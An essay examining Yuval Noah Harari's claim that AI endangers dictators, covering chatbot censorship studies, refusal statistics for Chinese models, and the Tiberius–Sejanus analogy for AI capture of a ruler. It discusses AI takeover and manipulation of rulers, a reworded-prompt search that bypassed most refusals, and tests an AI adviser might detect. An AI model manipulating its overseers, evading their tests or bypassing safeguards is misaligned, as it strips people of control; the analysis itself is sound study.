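# Yuval Noah Harari's argument that AI endangers dictators

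## What Harari claims and how he came to it

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian who writes large-scale histories for general readers. A medievalist by training, he became known for *Sapiens* and *Homo Deus*, and his books have sold more than 50 million copies, according to *Yuval Noah Harari*, an interview in the Spanish newspaper El País (Jiménez Barca, 2026). His 2024 book, *Nexus*, is about information networks such as churches, bureaucracies, newspapers and computer systems, which let large numbers of people share information and act together. Its tenth chapter is about what AI will do to dictators, whereas commentators on AI and politics usually focus on democracies. According to SuperSummary's study guide, *Nexus*, the chapter starts from the fact that authoritarian and totalitarian regimes already control more than half of the world's population.

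Harari argues that AI may make centralised rule more efficient than it has ever been, but will also cause trouble for the ruler. Rulers already have difficulty controlling AI, because nobody can frighten a chatbot that contradicts the official line. They also risk capture, in which someone or something that formally serves the ruler comes to control the ruler's decisions. An autocrat who relies on AI for information could become its puppet, as Harari says the emperor Tiberius did with his commander Sejanus.

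Harari does not say that AI is bad for dictators on balance. In *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview with the Romanian news site Spotmedia, he said he feared "new surveillance empires managed by millions of AIs". The Securitate, the secret police of communist Romania, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers at its height, but it could not watch everyone all the time. Phones, cameras and microphones could record everyone constantly, and AI could analyse the recordings. He added that Iran already uses facial recognition to catch women who drive without a hijab, and may confiscate their cars. Deccan Herald's review, *Will AI shape our political future*, reasonably calls the whole position a mixed bag for totalitarian regimes.

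Harari warns dictators that AI could harm them, and he also warns everyone else that dictators could let AI gain power. In a passage from the book, reposted by Newwz Space, he writes that "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield is probably the dictators". So even readers with no sympathy for autocrats have a reason to care whether one of them loses control.

### Centralised and distributed networks

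Harari sorts governments by how information moves through them. He explained this to Nathan Gardels in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview for the magazine Noema given before the American election of November 2024. A dictatorship is a centralised network, in which information flows to one hub that makes the decisions and sends out orders. A democracy is a distributed network. In the United States, a lot of information reaches Washington, but companies, associations and private individuals pass much of it among themselves and make most decisions without asking the government. A democracy also has what Harari calls self-correcting mechanisms, such as elections, courts and a free press, which can find and undo mistakes made at the centre.

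Harari describes the Cold War as a contest between two methods of processing information. The Soviet Union sent all its information to Moscow, where officials could not work through it fast enough. They made bad decisions, above all about the economy, and the system had no mechanism to correct them. The United States spread the work across many places and could replace officials who got things wrong. AI might reverse the result, because the quantity of data that overwhelmed Soviet officials makes an AI system better. Harari presented this to Gardels as a hypothesis that not everyone accepts. He also objected that AI is fallible too, and that a "Leninist AI" at the centre of a state without self-correcting mechanisms would sooner or later make a terrible mistake that nobody could put right.

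Another difficulty is that the comparison assumes Soviet planners failed mainly because they lacked processing power. They also worked from false figures, since factory managers who missed a target had good reason to report that they had met it. A faster computer in Moscow would not have corrected those figures, which bears on what AI could do for a ruler.

### Two senses of "dictator's dilemma"

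Political scientists call the problem of false reports the dictator's dilemma, a term the economist Ronald Wintrobe used in the 1990s. A ruler who governs by fear cannot learn what subjects and officials really think, because they are afraid to say it. The more power the ruler has over them, the more reason they have to pretend to be loyal. Repression therefore deprives the ruler of the information needed to know whom to repress.

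Harari uses the same phrase for a different problem, which rests on what AI researchers call the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system reliably do what those in charge of it want. His standard example is Facebook in Myanmar in 2016 and 2017. As he told Spotmedia, the company gave its algorithms the goal of making people spend more time on the site, and the algorithms found by trial and error that hatred and outrage did this best. Facebook estimated internally that 53 per cent of the videos people watched in Myanmar had started playing automatically, without anyone choosing them. Conspiracy theories about the Rohingya minority spread in this way and helped fuel a campaign of ethnic cleansing, consequences that Facebook had not foreseen.

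An autocrat who runs a country through AI faces the same difficulty with more at stake. A surveillance system strong enough to crush all resistance is also, according to the Deccan Herald review, strong enough to act at times against the autocrat's own interests. The natural remedy is to appoint people who can inspect the system, overrule it and switch it off, but people with that much authority over the state could also use it against the autocrat. The dictator's dilemma, in Harari's sense, is that an autocrat risks either becoming the AI's puppet or being restrained by the people appointed to control it.

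Only the first half of that is new, namely a subordinate that may outmatch the ruler and that threats do not affect. Autocrats have always had to live with generals and police chiefs strong enough to overthrow them, and many have managed it by setting one against another. Wintrobe's dilemma is caused by fear, whereas Harari's arises because fear no longer works.

### From obedient tool to dangerous subordinate

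Six years before *Nexus*, Harari held nearly the opposite view of AI and obedience. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, an essay in the October issue of The Atlantic, Harari (2018) argued that people should fear AI because it "will probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel". He called it "a tool and a weapon" that would help people who already had power to get more.

Harari already compared the Soviet Union with the United States in the essay, and his conclusion was gloomy. He argued that a government that ignores privacy and puts complete data on a billion people into one database will train better algorithms than one that respects privacy and has partial data on a million. The wish to concentrate everything in one place was the main handicap of authoritarian regimes in the twentieth century, he wrote, but it might become their decisive advantage in the twenty-first. He also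 imagined a North Korea that makes its citizens wear biometric bracelets. If a citizen looks at a picture of Kim Jong Un and the sensors register higher blood pressure and activity in the amygdala, that person could be in the gulag the next day. Such a bracelet would do much to solve Wintrobe's dilemma, because it would measure what frightened people refuse to say. In 2018, then, Harari expected technology to free dictators from their old problem, and he had not yet argued that it would create a new one.

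The new argument appears in a public conversation with Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, which the movement RadicalxChange hosted on 30 June 2020. Barmé (2020), the editor of China Heritage, published the transcript that October. Tang had suggested that people might keep several AI assistants and compare their advice. Harari agreed that this plurality could help. He then said that dictatorships are "far more vulnerable to this kind of algorithmic takeover", although people worry most about democracies when they imagine algorithms taking over. He meant that algorithms gather power because officials come to rely on them, not through a robot rebellion. In such a takeover, a prime minister stays in office while an algorithm makes the important decisions, for reasons too complicated for the prime minister to follow.

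Harari built an example around the Chinese Communist Party, which he called his favourite setting for a science fiction novel he might write. In his story, the Party lets an algorithm choose officials in local cities and branches. The Politburo, its top leadership, exempts its own seats because they are too political. The algorithm constantly collects data on all 80 million members and learns from experience. Soon nobody in the Party understands why it promotes one person and passes over another, but they trust it. If the Politburo later becomes alarmed, it is too late, because the algorithm has already appointed everyone lower down. The only thing missing, Harari said, was for "the people higher up to develop enough trust in the algorithm", and in an authoritarian regime that means a handful of people.

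The example is a thought experiment, and Harari named no government that had begun to put it into practice. Its last step is also weaker than the others. Officials do not obey an algorithm just because they owe their posts to it. The Politburo could still give them orders, and they would have the usual motives to comply. The leadership would no longer understand whom it had promoted or why, which is a serious loss for a party that rules through its officials, but the algorithm would not have taken over.

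Harari's 2020 talk is compatible with his 2018 essay. The algorithm in the Party's personnel office does the job it was given without rebelling, and it gradually gains power because people stop checking its work. Harari also kept his 2018 vision of total surveillance, and in the same 2020 conversation he called a new kind of totalitarianism the biggest danger.

Harari's argument changed most with *Nexus*. He told Gardels that AI is "not a tool. It's an agent", meaning that it makes decisions and may manipulate the people around it. No Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, he argued, but powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them, and a dictator who adopts AI takes on a subordinate more powerful than any of those. He added that autocrats tend to be paranoid, and paranoid people are easy to manipulate.

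This second route to capture is hard to reconcile with the first. The takeover Harari described in 2020 depends on leaders trusting the algorithm, and a paranoid ruler seems the least likely person to let it make appointments. The two routes are compatible only if a ruler who distrusts every human adviser would trust a machine.

### The interviews of 2026

Harari has since argued that people do make that exception. In his August interview with The Economist, which ИноСМИ published in Russian as *ИИ нас победит* (2026), he says that trust is moving from humans to algorithms. His examples are people who distrust bankers but trust the algorithms behind cryptocurrencies, and people who distrust editors but rely on the algorithms that fill their social media feeds. This is some support for the ingredient he found missing in 2020, but people investing or reading news risk far less by misplacing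 their trust than a ruler does.

Harari has become more specific about the problem of control. In a New York Times podcast interview in May, *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump’s Core Delusion*, Ezra Klein (2026) asked whether AI might draw people back towards shared answers. Harari thought there was a chance, because disregarding the truth makes a model harder to train. A Russian developer, he said, has to give a model enormous amounts of data and then teach it to say that Russia is a democracy, and teaching a model to lie only in certain cases is a hard engineering problem. He conceded that a regime with enough money can solve it for its top priority, and that Saudi Arabia could make sure its AI never criticises Mohammed bin Salman. But a regime that tries this on too many subjects, he said, will get "a very crappy A.I."

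His warnings about loss of control now cover every kind of government. He told Klein that AI would build a financial system no human understands, and that the presidents of the United States, China and Russia would be among those lost in it. The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) records him saying in London on 5 October that no less intelligent entity has ever controlled a more intelligent one. If so, this applies to parliaments as much as to dictators. In the ИноСМИ translation, he expects AI to take over within ten years if development keeps accelerating, but says that in 2026 humans are still in control and can choose otherwise. He has largely dropped the idea of a machine that always obeys, and in another talk, *The next 50 years*, he mocked Silicon Valley for promising to create a god that will be our slave.

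More recently, Harari has also warned about foreign control. He told Klein that AI systems will at first be loyal to at most two countries, the United States and China, and later probably only to themselves. K-News' *Харари* (2026), a Kyrgyz report on a talk in Prague, has a headline announcing a coming age of digital vassal states. Foreign control increases the danger of capture for an autocrat outside the two leading countries, because a powerful AI system serving him may be controlled by a foreign government or company before it escapes human control altogether.

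Harari still makes a narrower version of the argument about control, in which a regime can have some success. He has not withdrawn the argument about capture, but he now applies it so broadly that the dictator's special weakness matters less to it than it did in *Nexus*.

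## The chatbot that cannot be punished

The first of Harari's two arguments is about speech. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Dictators control what people say by frightening them.
2. A chatbot feels no fear.
3. A chatbot may say forbidden things, either because someone built it to or because it learned to.
4. Therefore a dictator's usual means of controlling speech fails against chatbots.

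Harari gave a short version of the argument in an October 2023 speech to a space congress in Baku. He said dictatorships should be afraid of AI because they work by silencing and terrorising people, and it is hard to terrorise a machine. *Empire of darkness* (Simpson, 2023) reports that he then asked what a twenty-first-century Stalin would do to a dissenting bot: "Send it to Bot Gulag?" *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a Philosophy Now review of his later book, reduces the argument to the same joke.

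In *Nexus*, Harari asks what the Russian government, which calls its invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation", could do about a chatbot that calls it a war. Exiles or a foreign company might have designed the chatbot to do so. Or a chatbot the government had approved might pick up the word from what it reads, which would be a case of the alignment problem.

A Russian citizen who did the same would have good reason to be afraid. Parliament amended the Criminal Code in March 2022, shortly after the full-scale invasion. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a technical report on a European language model, describes the amendments as making public opposition to the invasion a crime, with sentences of up to 15 years. They punish people who spread "false information" about the armed forces, which carries the longest sentences, or who repeatedly "discredit" them. The amendments do not mention the word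 "war", and people have reason to fear using it because prosecutors largely decide whether a particular sentence containing it is a crime.

So the first premise fits Russia, but fear is only one way autocracies control speech. In a 2013 study of Chinese social media, the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors left a lot of harsh criticism online and concentrated on deleting posts that could bring people together for collective action. Roberts later described much of Chinese censorship as friction, which makes information so tiresome to find that most people give up. Deletion and friction don't depend on the speaker being afraid, so they can work on a chatbot too.

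### Frightening the people behind the chatbot

Although chatbots feel no fear, a dictator can control a commercial chatbot by threatening the company behind it, just as dictators have controlled newspapers by threatening their editors and owners. The company has directors, staff and a licence to lose, and it can retrain the model, filter its answers or withdraw it altogether. In some ways this makes a chatbot easier to silence than a person, because the company can change every copy it runs in one night and nobody goes to prison and becomes a martyr.

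China already works this way. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes the rules that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has built up since March 2022. Platforms whose recommendation systems could affect "public opinion" or "social mobilization" must list them in a national registry, along with an assessment of their own risks. They must update the entry when the system changes, and a major update can trigger a security review. The regulator published the first batch of filings in August 2022, including those from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Similar rules for generative AI add identity checks on users and human review of politically sensitive functions.

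China's measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, also cover what a model may say. Providers must restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. These terms are broad, and a company risks more by letting something forbidden through than by blocking something harmless. As Gunitsky (2026) points out in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, private companies build even China's most advanced models, so the state has to control the models by putting pressure on the companies. The state depends on their engineers, but it can still act against a company whose chatbot produces forbidden content.

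The method works less well on people the state cannot reach. Moscow cannot easily frighten a company in California or a group of exiles in Berlin. It can block their websites, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run on their own computer. This is the best case for Harari's "by design" version of the third premise.

Even then, the state can usually still punish the person using the chatbot. A Russian who asks a foreign chatbot about Ukraine and reads the word "war" could have read the same on any foreign news site. If they repeat it in public, the 2022 law still applies to them. Bots that post on social media by themselves are a harder case, because their posts reach the audience without passing through a person who fears punishment. But platforms can delete a bot's posts just as they delete a person's, and they can close its account without a trial.

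### A presenter who cannot defect

A speaker who cannot be frightened can also be useful to a dictator. In November 2024 Margarita Simonyan, editor-in-chief of the Russian state's international broadcaster RT, told the newspaper Vedomosti that many of RT's presenters were artificial, with invented faces and voices. Meduza's *At the Margaritas of madness* (2024) quotes her in translation as saying that they need no salary or insurance and do not call her in tears in the middle of the night. She adds that they "won't get arrested, and the police won't raid their homes", and calls this both wonderful and terrifying. She said RT at first used Western neural networks but began developing its own after the invasion of Ukraine.

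Gunitsky, a political scientist, compares these presenters with Marina Ovsyannikova, a Russian state television journalist who ran onto a news broadcast with an anti-war sign shortly after the invasion. Fear did not stop her, although she could guess the consequences. An artificial presenter that reads out a script will never do what she did. Its immunity to fear, which Harari treats as a danger to the regime, hardly matters in this job because it has no views of its own for fear to suppress.

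A presenter that reads a script, however, is much simpler than a chatbot that composes its own answers. A weekly programme on Zvezda, the Russian Defence Ministry's television channel, comes a little closer to what Harari has in mind. 404 Media's *Russian State TV Launches AI Generated News Satire Show* describes the programme's host, "Natasha", as an avatar modelled on the journalist Nataliya Metlina. According to the channel's advertisements, a neural network chooses the topics and generates the videos, including one of Emmanuel Macron in hair curlers and a pink robe. If the advertisements are accurate, a military broadcaster already lets a machine choose its material. But the editors of a weekly programme have time to remove anything embarrassing. Harari's argument is strongest for live conversation, because a chatbot answers the public at once and nobody can read each answer first.

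### Refusing, repeating and contradicting

A chatbot asked a politically dangerous question can refuse to answer, repeat the official line or contradict it. Harari's example requires a chatbot that contradicts the official line, but most of the research measures refusals, which are easier to count.

In the most careful recent experiment, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models: four from Chinese companies (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi), four from American ones and two small open-weight models. The 216 requests were written in the voice of an ordinary citizen seeking help with something lawful and peaceful. Half were for help organising other people, for example in a petition or a one-day strike, and half were for help with research or writing the citizen would do alone. Half supported the government and half opposed it. Each request came in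 three versions, set in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, with only the names of the cities and the government changed. A model that is merely cautious about politics should treat the three versions alike.

The Chinese models did not. These are the shares of the English-language requests that each group refused outright:

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
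|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

In one case Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in Canada. When the researchers changed the cities to Chinese ones, it declined and recommended official channels.

The Chinese models also refused 59.7 per cent of requests for help with organising, against 32.6 per cent of those for solitary work. Even when the citizen wanted to support the government, refusals rose from 23.6 per cent for solitary work to 53.7 per cent for organising. Opposing the government added 15 percentage points to the refusal rate, while organising added 27. For non-political activities such as a charity book drive, organising added only 8. Although nobody can frighten a chatbot, the models' refusals resemble the pattern that King, Pan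 and Roberts found among human censors in China a decade earlier.

The experiment cannot show that Chinese law caused this. The American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, although no Chinese regulator supervises them. Liu and colleagues also compared the two groups on a different set of requests, all harmful, but the result was weak. The gap between Chinese and American refusals was 18.4 points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones, but about a quarter of the possible ways of reassigning the eight models to the two groups would have given a difference at least that big. The difference disappeared when they left out two of the American models. Another study from this year, by Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu in the journal PNAS Nexus, did find that Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions substantially more often than other models do. The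 evidence that Chinese models treat China as a special case is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much they refuse overall.

Counting refusals also misses some of the control. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models often avoided the task without refusing, by sending the user to an official channel or hedging until the answer was useless. They did this in 23 per cent of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2 per cent in English. This is probably better for a regime than a refusal, because users can tell from a refusal that the subject is forbidden.

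The "learning" half of the third premise may work against Harari, because a chatbot can also learn to repeat the official line, which helps a dictator more than silence does. Harari imagines a chatbot that learns dissenting views from what it reads. But most Russian-language web pages come from inside Russia, where the law of 2022 applies and people write in fear of punishment. *TildeOpen LLM* argues that Russian text about the war gives disproportionate weight to the state's view because the law has suppressed the alternatives, and its developers filtered their Russian data for that reason.

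The effect reaches beyond Russia. A 2025 audit cited in the same report found that ten leading chatbots repeated false stories from a Russian propaganda network in about a third of their answers. Someone only had to put enough text where the models would pick it up, and no official in Moscow had to threaten anyone at the companies that made them. A paper in Nature this year similarly found that state-controlled media appear in training data and can make a model's answers more favorable to the leaders and institutions those media promote.

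### Russian models and the war

There is less evidence about Russia, whose war gave Harari his example. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compares four free models that developers adapted from the same base model for different language communities. One of them, Saiga, is for Russian. The researchers asked the models in Ukrainian, Russian and English about ten disputed wartime claims, including the Kremlin's justification of the war as "denazification" and its denial of the atrocities at Bucha and Mariupol. A model's training text, the languages it covered and the format of the question affected its answers more than the community it was meant for.

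This gives Harari some support. If the format of a question can change a model's answer about Bucha, a government cannot assume that a model made for Russians will always give the official Russian account. But critics of the government cannot rely on the model to contradict that account either, since a different format could bring it back.

*Generic visuality of war?* (2025) compared the Russian image generator Kandinsky with its American rival Midjourney. Midjourney produced a picture for every prompt about the war, including prompts for events that never happened, such as a NATO occupation of Ukraine. Kandinsky blocked 49 per cent of the prompts, and it blocked the word "Ukraine" entirely. It even blocked some prompts for pictures of Russia's "liberation" of Ukrainian cities, the Kremlin's own term for their capture.

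Kandinsky's developers seem to have thought it safer to block much of the subject than to train the model to produce pictures the government would like. That protects the company from the embarrassment Harari describes, but it also deprives the Kremlin of some free propaganda. Neither study covers YandexGPT or GigaChat, the best-known Russian chatbots, so they do not show how often a chatbot that Russians ordinarily use would call the war a war.

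### How well censorship holds

Harari could reply that a regime needs a model that refuses consistently, even when the user changes the language or wording, and here the evidence is better for him. Setting a request in China instead of a foreign democracy raised the Chinese models' refusals by 62 points when the request was in English, but by only about 20 when it was in Chinese. Counting deflections as refusals narrows the gap but does not close it. In a separate test, an automated search for rewordings of the same request got past 74.5 per cent of the Chinese models' English-language refusals.

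Chinese censorship can survive leaks of this kind because it does not depend on keeping every citizen from ever reading a forbidden sentence. The authorities have long tolerated determined people who get around internet controls, since most users do not bother. Someone who rewords a question many times until a chatbot answers is similarly determined, and has found the answer in private. The leak endangers the regime when that person publishes the method and makes it easy for everyone else.

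Harari also has a reply about training: a model has to recognise a subject to suppress it, and people who live under censorship become good at allusion. During China's protests against covid restrictions in November 2022, demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper so that there were no forbidden words to censor. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that systems trained on a frightened population learn from evasive and censored signals. If a developer removed every mention of the protests from the training data, the model might fail to recognise that a question about blank paper was political.

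The Chinese models do not seem to have this problem yet, at least with plainly worded requests. Liu and colleagues asked them to say whether each request involved organising other people, without carrying it out. Three of the four did so without objecting, and they correctly classified 95.2 per cent of the solitary criticisms of government as involving no organising. The fourth, Doubao, refused to classify many of the requests to organise political activity in China. The models can distinguish criticism from organising, even though they refuse a good deal of both. It looks as if their developers left the political knowledge in and restricted what the models do with it. This keeps a model good at recognising forbidden subjects, but a reworded question can still bring out the knowledge. Removing the knowledge would prevent that but make the model worse at recognising those subjects. This is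 a more precise version of Harari's warning to Klein about the "crappy" AI of a regime that censors too much, and he is probably right that no developer can avoid both problems completely.

Stricter filters also raise more false alarms. Anastasopoulos and Lian make this point about surveillance, but it applies equally to chatbots. Suppose that one question in ten thousand is forbidden and that a filter judges 99 per cent of questions correctly. Out of a million questions, it will stop 99 of the 100 forbidden ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Making the filter stricter will usually stop a few more forbidden questions and many more harmless ones.

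Harari's conclusion requires a regime to lose control of what its chatbots say, and none of these studies shows that happening. They do show that control is incomplete and has drawbacks, some of them for the ruler. Autocrats tolerate some criticism because it tells them about corrupt officials and failing policies. Across all three settings, the Chinese models refused 42 per cent of requests to write or research criticism that did not involve organising anyone. Liu and colleagues point out that such refusals lose information the ruler could have used. The ruler then knows less about the country and has to rely more on the remaining sources, human or machine.

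## Sejanus and Tiberius as a model of capture

Harari's second argument is about capture, which depends on who controls the reports that reach the ruler. His example is Tiberius, the second Roman emperor, who ruled from AD 14 to 37, and Lucius Aelius Sejanus, the commander of his bodyguard. In the passage from *Nexus* that Newwz Space reposted, Harari writes that the easiest way for an AI to seize power would be by "ingratiating itself with some paranoid Tiberius". Sejanus's rise fits the argument well, but his fall fits it less well. Most of the evidence for both comes from writers hostile to the two men.

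### How Sejanus won the emperor's trust

Sejanus was a knight, a member of the Roman elite ranking just below the senators. In AD 14 Tiberius made him joint commander of the Praetorian Guard, alongside his father. Within a year the father left to govern Egypt and Sejanus held the command alone, as de la Bédoyère (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of Sejanus*. Tiberius did not appoint a second commander, who might have watched Sejanus.

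Some years later Sejanus moved the guardsmen from quarters scattered across Rome into a single camp. Tacitus explains in *The Annals*, the fullest ancient history of the reign, that they could then all receive orders at the same time, and adds that Sejanus chose their officers himself. Champlin (2012), in *Seianus Augustus*, puts the Guard at 10,000 men and calls it the only significant military force in Italy.

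Tiberius hid his thoughts from almost everyone but spoke freely to Sejanus. Tiberius's son Drusus complained that the emperor had brought in a stranger to help him govern while he had a son living. Drusus died in AD 23, and Sejanus lost his most powerful critic. Eight years later Sejanus's former wife alleged that Sejanus had arranged to poison Drusus, and a doctor and a servant confirmed it under torture. This is poor evidence, and Champlin thinks there is a good case that somebody invented the murder after Sejanus's fall.

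The most likely heirs were now the sons of Agrippina, the widow of Tiberius's adopted son Germanicus. According to Tacitus, Sejanus turned the emperor against her by sending agents who posed as her friends and warned her that Tiberius meant to poison her. At dinner she refused to eat. Tiberius noticed, handed her some fruit himself and saw her pass it untouched to the servants. He then told his mother that nobody should be surprised if he was harsh with a woman who took him for a poisoner.

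In this story Sejanus deceives Agrippina but tells Tiberius nothing false. Tiberius draws the wrong conclusion from something he has seen for himself. Checking an adviser's reports in person is therefore not enough if the adviser can also influence how other people behave.

### Visitors and letters

In AD 25 Sejanus asked to marry Drusus's widow, Livilla. Tiberius put him off and told him that leading Romans already resented his rise. Sejanus was alarmed and, according to Tacitus, decided to persuade the emperor to live outside Rome. He would then control access to Tiberius, and most of the letters too, since his soldiers carried them. He expected the ageing emperor, weakened by solitude, to hand over more of the work of government. Sejanus could also stop receiving crowds of callers at his own house, which would make people envy him less.

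Tiberius had his own reasons to leave. Around this time the Senate tried Votienus Montanus for insulting the emperor, and a conscientious witness insisted on repeating every insult. Tiberius was appalled to hear what people said about him in private, and decided to avoid the Senate. In this he differs from Wintrobe's dictators, who want the truth but cannot get it.

Tiberius left Rome in AD 26. On the journey south, he was dining in a cave by the sea when rocks fell from its mouth and buried several servants. The other guests ran. Soldiers found Sejanus on his hands and knees over the emperor, shielding him from the stones. Tacitus writes that from then on Tiberius trusted Sejanus's advice, however harmful, because Sejanus seemed to care nothing for his own safety.

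The following year Tiberius settled on Capri, a harbourless island three miles from the mainland, where sentries could see anyone who landed. Cassius Dio, in his *Roman History*, says that Sejanus won over the emperor's companions so completely that they told him everything Tiberius said or did, "whereas no one informed Tiberius of what Sejanus did".

Sejanus also influenced what people in Rome chose to report. In AD 28 four former magistrates wanted to become consuls, which required his support. One of them coaxed Titius Sabinus, a loyal friend of Agrippina's family, into complaining about Sejanus and Tiberius while the other three listened from a space above the ceiling. They wrote to the emperor, who demanded that the Senate punish Sabinus. Their report of what Sabinus said was probably accurate, but they had sought out his complaints because Sejanus controlled access to the consulship,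 and nobody had a similar reason to tell Tiberius about the trap.

Later that year senators and knights travelled to the coast opposite Capri and waited day and night for an audience. They could reach Sejanus only by bribing him or joining in his schemes. Until her death in AD 29, Tiberius's mother, Livia, was the one person who could still restrain Sejanus. Tiberius had obeyed her all his life, and Tacitus says that Sejanus did not dare to put himself above her.

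### The letter from Capri

Tiberius made Sejanus consul for AD 31, with himself as colleague. Suetonius, in *The Life of Tiberius*, says he did this to get Sejanus off Capri. Cassius Dio writes that Tiberius, from a distance, then sent Sejanus and the Senate contradictory letters. He wrote in one that he was dying and in another that he was in excellent health and about to arrive. He praised Sejanus and then criticised him, and he honoured some of Sejanus's friends while disgracing others. The honours kept Sejanus from feeling that he had to rebel, while the snubs left him unsure that a rebellion would succeed. When people in Rome began to avoid Sejanus, Tiberius concluded that it was safe to act.

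Tiberius secretly gave command of the Guard to Naevius Sutorius Macro, who reached Rome by night on 17 October and shared the plan with one of the consuls and the commander of the night watch. At dawn Macro met Sejanus outside the temple where the Senate was gathering and told him in confidence that he had brought a letter granting Sejanus the tribunician power, the legal authority that would make him the emperor's partner in government. Sejanus hurried in, delighted. Macro then showed the guardsmen outside his new commission, promised them rewards and sent them back to camp, and the night watch took their place.

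The long, rambling letter contained a mild criticism of Sejanus, then other business, then another criticism, and only at the end an order to keep him under guard. Sejanus sat through it because each complaint seemed trivial. When the consul called him forward, he asked, "Me? you are calling me?", since he was no longer used to taking orders. The Senate had him executed the same day. Tiberius had been far from certain of success. Suetonius describes him watching for signals from a cliff, with ships ready in case he had to flee.

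Cassius Dio never explains how Tiberius managed to plan all this without Sejanus finding out, even though the emperor's companions reported everything to Sejanus. Josephus, in *The Antiquities of the Jews*, does explain how Tiberius learned of the danger. Antonia, the widow of Tiberius's brother, discovered that Sejanus was plotting against the emperor. She wrote down everything she knew and sent the letter to Capri with Pallas, her most trusted slave. On this account, Sejanus fell because Antonia could reach Tiberius through a messenger Sejanus did not control.

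The story may not be true. Nicols (1975), in *Antonia and Sejanus*, argues that later writers invented Antonia's decisive role. Josephus probably got the story from the family of the Jewish king Agrippa I, a friend of Antonia's who was away in Palestine when Sejanus fell. Cassius Dio mentions a secret letter from Antonia about Sejanus only in a much later anecdote about her secretary's memory, not in his account of the fall. Even without Antonia, Tiberius managed to appoint Macro and send him to Rome with detailed instructions, so Sejanus cannot have controlled every route off the island.

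Macro kept command of the Guard and took charge of extracting confessions under torture. Tiberius forwarded these to the Senate, which only had to condemn the accused. Macro also befriended Caligula, the likely heir. Tiberius died in AD 37. According to a later book of the *Annals*, Macro had him smothered when he unexpectedly revived after Caligula had begun to take power. In other ancient accounts, Caligula was responsible or the death was natural, so the charge against Macro remains unproved. Macro's appointment still illustrates the dictator's dilemma in Harari's sense well, because Tiberius could remove one dangerous commander only by giving the same soldiers to another.

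### Was Tiberius a puppet?

Harari's description of Tiberius as a puppet goes further than the evidence. De la Bédoyère warns that the story depends on Roman historians, above all Tacitus, whose main purpose was to portray Tiberius as a sinister and manipulative tyrant. Tacitus wrote about eighty years after the events, and most of his account of the years 29 to 31 is lost, so the detailed narrative of Sejanus's fall comes from Cassius Dio, who wrote nearly two centuries after it. The famous passage about visitors and letters describes what Sejanus was privately thinking, and Tacitus may well have inferred the plan from what happened later.

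Tacitus follows most earlier historians in blaming Sejanus for Tiberius's retirement, but he has doubts because Tiberius went on living in the same isolation for six years after Sejanus's death. Suetonius makes a similar point about the persecutions. Tiberius became crueller after Sejanus died, so Sejanus had probably been giving him opportunities he wanted, not urging him on. These arguments are better than most in the ancient sources because they rest on public facts rather than anyone's secret motives.

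Many people also had reason to exaggerate Sejanus's control. A ruler who claims that a wicked adviser misled him escapes some of the blame, and so do the senators who voted for the adviser's statues. Cassius Dio reports that immediately after the execution, Romans blamed Sejanus for their past misfortunes and said that Tiberius had either known nothing or acted against his will. They changed their minds when the trials continued. Tiberius wrote in a short autobiography that he had punished Sejanus for persecuting Germanicus's children. Suetonius objects that Tiberius killed one of them when he already suspected Sejanus, and another after Sejanus was dead.

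Champlin accepts that Sejanus was the main link between Capri and Rome, and that this increased his power enormously. But Sejanus also had relatives and friends throughout the aristocracy, and by AD 31 he was the emperor's junior colleague and, in effect, his heir, so senators had ordinary political reasons to support him. Champlin finds no good evidence that Sejanus conspired against Tiberius. He agrees with the historian Ronald Syme that the only plot we can safely assume is "the plot devised and executed by Tiberius Caesar".

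The evidence suggests that Tiberius delegated too much, listened to too few people and let Sejanus steer some of his decisions, perhaps including terrible ones. But he was not a puppet, because he could still take the power back.

### How an AI adviser would differ

Sejanus's influence depended on Tiberius making decisions alone, getting most of his information by one route, and distrusting everyone else. Harari thinks democracies resist capture because they lack the first two conditions. But the same conditions also helped to destroy Sejanus. Tiberius needed nobody's consent to dismiss him, and because the two men communicated by letter, Sejanus could not see what Tiberius was preparing. Tiberius's distrust of everyone else may also have spread to Sejanus.

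The Roman case helps explain why a paranoid ruler might trust an AI, since Tiberius was deeply suspicious but made an exception for Sejanus. However, Sejanus had served him for twelve years and then apparently risked his life for him. An AI has no life to risk, so a ruler would need some other reason to trust it, perhaps that its warnings had proved correct, or simply that he believed a machine could not want his throne.

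Sejanus wanted to marry into the imperial family and share supreme power. An AI adviser need not have such ambitions, and without them it has less reason to isolate the ruler or ruin his heirs. It could still do great damage by pursuing a badly chosen goal, as Facebook's algorithms did in Myanmar. A ruler also could not trap it as Tiberius trapped Sejanus, by luring him into the Senate with the promise of a title.

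An AI adviser would be easier to control in some respects. It has no relatives in government, whereas Sejanus had so many relatives and friends in the Senate that the consul who arrested him was afraid to put his fate to a general vote. A ruler can also test an AI in ways that were impossible with Sejanus. He can put the same question to several systems from different makers, or invent a conspiracy and see what the adviser reports. These tests work only if the system does not detect them and the ruler, or someone he trusts, understands the results.

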